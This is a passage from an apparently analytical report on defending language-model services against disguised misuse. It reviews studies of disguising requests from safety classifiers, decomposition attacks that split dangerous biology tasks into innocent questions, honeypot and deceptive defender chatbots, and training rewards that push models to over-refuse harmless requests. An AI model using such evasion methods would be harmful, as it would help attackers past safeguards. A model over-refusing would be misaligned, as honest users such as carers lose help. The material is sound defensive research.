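The earlier example with a committed provider assumed that disguise reduces an attacker's payoff by a tenth of the answer's value. Cunningham and colleagues measured a closely related loss, the drop in a model's accuracy when requests are disguised. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally. Its accuracy fell to 49% with one method of hiding the question and answer from a classifier, and to 32.3% with another. The disguises therefore eliminated between a third and a little over half of the correct answers.

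If disguise reduced the answer's value to attackers by a third, the provider in the example could refuse about 39% of flagged users, instead of 11%, before disguise became worthwhile. At that rate, it would stop about 35 attackers instead of 10, but turn away 194 honest users instead of 54. Attackers may, however, find disguises that reduce the answer's value less. A poisoner who poses as a carer loses none of it, because a carer would get the answer the poisoner wants.

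### Baits and misleading answers

Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, try to get suspected attackers to reveal more. Their system adds bait to the chatbot's safe reply. The bait is usually a follow-up question that hints at something forbidden without giving usable details. An honest user can treat it as an ordinary clarifying question, but an attacker who thinks the chatbot is starting to give in is expected to ask for more. Another language model then judges whether the user's messages are dangerous.

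The system stopped 98% of the attacks in a test set, compared with 20% for GPT-4o's own defences. The test set contained no honest users, so a chatbot that refused every message would have scored 100%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, describe the paper as a very simple preprint and promise larger tests.

Their main measure, the Defense Efficacy Rate, is the share of requests that the system handles correctly. It treats a successful attack and a needless refusal as equally bad, which implies that the system should refuse only when the probability of an attack is above 50%. If 1% of users are attackers, a chatbot that answers everybody scores 99%, while one that refuses everyone flagged by the detector in the earlier example scores 95%.

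A second measure, the Honeypot Utility Score, rates the bait. It combines A, which is 0 if the attacker follows the bait and 1 if not, with F, which is 0 if the system's message is harmless and 1 if it amounts to a usable recipe. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2AF / (A + F). A harmonic mean is useful for combining two merits, because a low value of either one pulls it down. With A and F coded as faults, the results are strange:

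| What happens | A | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The attacker follows a harmless bait** | 0 | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |
| **The attacker follows the bait and gets a recipe** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **The attacker ignores a harmless bait** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **The attacker ignores the bait and gets a recipe** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A system that exposed an attacker by handing over the recipe would get the same score as one whose harmless bait failed. Wu and colleagues also report A and F separately, which is much more informative. Their average A of 0.08 suggests that simulated attackers followed the bait about nine times out of ten. That is an estimate of d, the share of attackers who reply suspiciously, but the value of a question also depends on e, the share of honest users who do. For example, a worried carer who reads a hint about a dangerous combination might well ask for more.

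*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that tries to waste the attacker's time. It uses four language-model agents. One stalls with vague replies, one gives answers that seem helpful but lead nowhere, one studies the attacker's methods, and one coordinates the others.

They tested it on 100 conversations in which an attacker starts innocently and gradually becomes more demanding. The results for individual types of attack imply the following totals:

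| Model | Successful attacks with HoneyTrap | With the best of four other defences |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 6 | 9 |
| **GPT-4** | 6 | 8 |
| **Llama 3.1** | 12 | 23 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 10 | 25 |

On the two GPT models, the advantage is two or three conversations. It is more convincing on the other two.

Li and colleagues also introduce measures of how often the defence misleads attackers and how many resources the attackers use up. They report improvements of 118% and 149%. Deception scores higher than a plain refusal on both measures, even when the refusal stops the attack just as well. Like Bimaj's Δ₃, a reward for using up the attacker's resources gives the chatbot a reason to prolong the conversation. The operator's gain is also unclear, since the delay may barely affect an automated attacker.

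Li and colleagues report that the defence does not affect benign queries. To test this, they assembled 100 harmless conversations on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Few of these would look like attacks, so they are a poor substitute for carers' questions about sedatives. As with the feigned compliance described earlier, misleading a carer by mistake would also be worse than refusing to answer.

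A defender can mislead an attacker more safely with a copy of the whole system. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence for web applications against language models that break into them without human direction. A language model plans decoys from the application's source code. Once a client's behaviour confirms that it is an attacker, the defence sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. In tests with ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were using by August 2026, the attackers compromised no real target, and every confirmed success was on the copy.

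Identifying an attacker has value here because the defender can then send them to a copy of the application, which protects the real one from everything they do afterwards. Unlike a ban, this also gives the attacker no obvious reason to come back under another name. A copy of a chatbot would be less safe, because an honest user sent to it by mistake would get useless or false answers.

### Rewards for refusing and for answering

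Training rewards can also have unintended effects. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* gives the defending model two rewards, one for avoiding harmful replies and one for refusing only harmful requests. Write h and s for their sizes. The defender's total is:

| Defender's reply | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | h + s | h − s |
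| **Harmful answer** | −h − s | — |
| **Harmless reply without a refusal** | h − s | h + s |

The attacking model receives the defender's payoffs with the signs reversed, so it gains when the defender refuses a harmless request. A real poisoner would gain nothing from such a refusal, but in training this payoff gives the attacking model an incentive to write harmless requests that look dangerous, which trains the defender not to refuse them.

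If answering a harmful request means giving a harmful answer, D_A is 2h + 2s and D_H is 2s. The refusal threshold is therefore

s / (h + 2s).

When h equals s, the threshold is one-third. A successful attack would count as twenty times as bad as a needless refusal only if h were nineteen times s.

These rewards also favour clarifying questions too strongly if the judging model counts a question as harmless and not as a refusal. A question then gets the same reward as an answer when the request is harmless, and a higher one when the request is harmful. The defender would do best to ask whenever p is below one-half and refuse otherwise, so it would never answer. The training has no penalty like c for the user's time, and each game ends after one reply, so nobody finds out whether the question helped. Separate training on ordinary conversations probably keeps the model from learning to ask too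 often.

Half of the training requests were harmful, far more than most services would receive. A model that learned this base rate would refuse too readily once deployed. If h equals s and 1% of users are attackers, it would behave like a defender for whom a successful attack is 198 times as bad as a needless refusal.

On a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, training reduced successful attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 74% to 37%. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it answered fell from 99.2% to 96.9%. If 100 of 10,000 users are attackers, that means 37 fewer successful attacks and 228 more needless refusals, which is worthwhile if the harm from a successful attack (k) is more than about six times the harm from a needless refusal (r). For a Llama model, the threshold is about 10r. Ordinary honest users would probably get fewer needless refusals,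 because the harmless test requests deliberately imitate attacks.

The paper's comparison with other methods shows that measuring safety alone can miss a large loss of usefulness. One method almost eliminated harmful replies from the same Llama model, but the share of harmless test prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

### Harm spread over many harmless questions

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who split a dangerous task into small, innocent-looking questions. The paper mentions a man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

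In one set of experiments, a weak language model without safeguards split up each task, sent the smaller questions to a strong model and assembled the answers. The tasks were 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about biology that well-guarded models usually refuse to answer. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The attacker got 50.6% right by splitting up the questions, while the weak model on its own did little better than guessing.

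This makes it hard to assign a value to k. Refusing to answer one small question may prevent the whole attack, or it may prevent nothing because the attacker can find the answer elsewhere. A chatbot that judges each message separately cannot distinguish these cases.

Brown and colleagues report how well detectors separate the two groups as an AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. A coin toss would give 0.5. The last two columns below are additional calculations, which assume that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that the operator accepts 5% false alarms, and that 1% of cases are attacks:

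| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One question at a time, standard detector** | 0.60 | 10% | 2% |
| **One question at a time, trained on such attacks** | 0.76 | 26% | 5% |
| **The user's history, larger model** | 0.86 | 45% | 8% |
| **Detector in this report's earlier examples** | 0.98 | 90% | 15% |

With k at twenty times r, the refusal threshold is just under 5%. A flag from the standard detector would not justify a refusal, but a flag based on the user's history would. Neither flag would justify a ban, because the threshold for a ban in the earlier example was 20%.

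The harmless cases in this test are also biology and computer security questions, split up in the same way. They resemble the attacks about as closely as a carer's questions resemble a poisoner's. A detector would distinguish attackers from the general public more easily.

To judge a user's history, the system keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious questions and shows them to a language model together. Keeping only the most recent questions works less well, because an attacker can push out the revealing ones by asking harmless ones. Even with the better method, an attacker who mixes in enough harmless questions raises the false-alarm rate considerably. The equilibrium models predict this, since the attacker's questions come to resemble an honest user's.

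A user's history helps detect an attack only if the user keeps the same account. An attacker who spreads the questions over several accounts looks like several users who each ask few suspicious questions.

### Accounts, bans and proof of identity

Providers sometimes publish threat reports on attackers they have found. A 2025 report from OpenAI, which Brown and colleagues discuss, covers people who used language models at every stage of applying for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, as honest applicants do, and the pattern became visible only across many requests.

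Such cases confirm that disguised attackers exist, but counts of banned accounts would not show how common they are. A thousand bans could mean about a thousand attackers, nearly all caught, or a hundred thousand attackers of whom the provider caught 1%. They could also mean only 200 people, if four out of five attackers open another account after each ban and the provider catches them again.

A detection reward depends most on the share of users who are attackers and the share who return after a ban. None of the measurements in this section provides either number. In the earlier calculation, assuming that only one ban in five keeps an attacker out raised the threshold for banning a user from 20% to 56%.

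A provider could estimate the share of attackers by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations, including those that no detector flagged. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to find ten. They would also miss any attacker disguised well enough to fool a human reader.

Verified access lets a provider rely less on guesses about users' intentions. The provider answers certain questions, such as how to exploit a software flaw, only for people who have proved who they are or whom they work for. This suits security work, where testers and attackers ask the same questions but testers usually have an employer or client who can vouch for them.

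Proof of identity changes the payoffs but does not reveal a user's type, since a security professional can also be an attacker. An attacker whose name is on file has more to lose when identified, which raises f, so the provider can deter attacks with fewer inspections. Bans are also harder to evade, and the provider can link questions that an attacker would otherwise spread over several accounts. Stolen or borrowed identities would weaken all three effects.

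Verification also keeps out honest users who have no suitable documents or do not want to share them. Suppose it deters 80 of 100 attackers and 10% of 9,900 honest users. It is then worthwhile if k is more than about 12 times r. The honest users it deters may not be a random tenth. For example, a carer who needs to know about sedatives in the middle of the night has no employer to vouch for the question, and may be too frightened or embarrassed to attach a name to it.
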